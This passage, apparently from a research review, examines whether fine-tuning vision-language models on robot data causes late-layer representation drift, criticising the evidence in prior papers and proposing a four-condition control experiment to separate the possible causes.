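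*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports that the middle layers changed most when language models were trained on coding, then mathematics, then medical questions. In ten open-weight models, CKA in the middle layers was between 0.41 and 0.61 after training. But the published table gives no scores for early or late layers, so it can't show that the middle changed most. The paper also reports fine-tuning twenty frontier models, ten of them closed, which would be an extraordinary undertaking for its single author. It is weak evidence against the finding that late layers change most, and learning several tasks in a row could plausibly affect a model differently from learning one.

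To isolate the effects of robot training, researchers need to fine-tune the same VLM on other data and compare the layers. Dalal and colleagues come closest to this test with their rebuilt version of knowledge insulation. Its backbone trained partly on general questions about images and received no gradients from the continuous action head. Its text representations stayed about as close to the VLM's as those of a frozen backbone. This suggests extra training doesn't always cause the drift seen in VLA-Adapter.

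It is only a partial control, however. Questions about images resemble the data the VLM had already trained on, so training on them should change it little. The original recipe also trains the backbone to predict action tokens, and if the rebuilt version does too, its backbone did learn from robot data. The published comparison gives one score per model, so it doesn't show whether the small remaining change was concentrated in the late layers.

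A fuller control would start several runs from the same VLM, with the same optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and trainable weights:

| Training data | What it would help separate |
|---|---|
| Robot images with the correct actions | The full effect of robot training |
| Robot images with actions from unrelated frames | Learning the action format and typical movements |
| Robot images with captions | Adapting to the look of the robot's camera images |
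| Ordinary photographs with a new labeling task | Fine-tuning on a new task in general |

If all four runs changed the late layers equally, the change would be a general effect of fine-tuning. If only the first two did, learning to output actions would be the more likely cause. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the pattern varies by chance. The published model pairs can't show this because most of them compare a single VLM with a single VLA.
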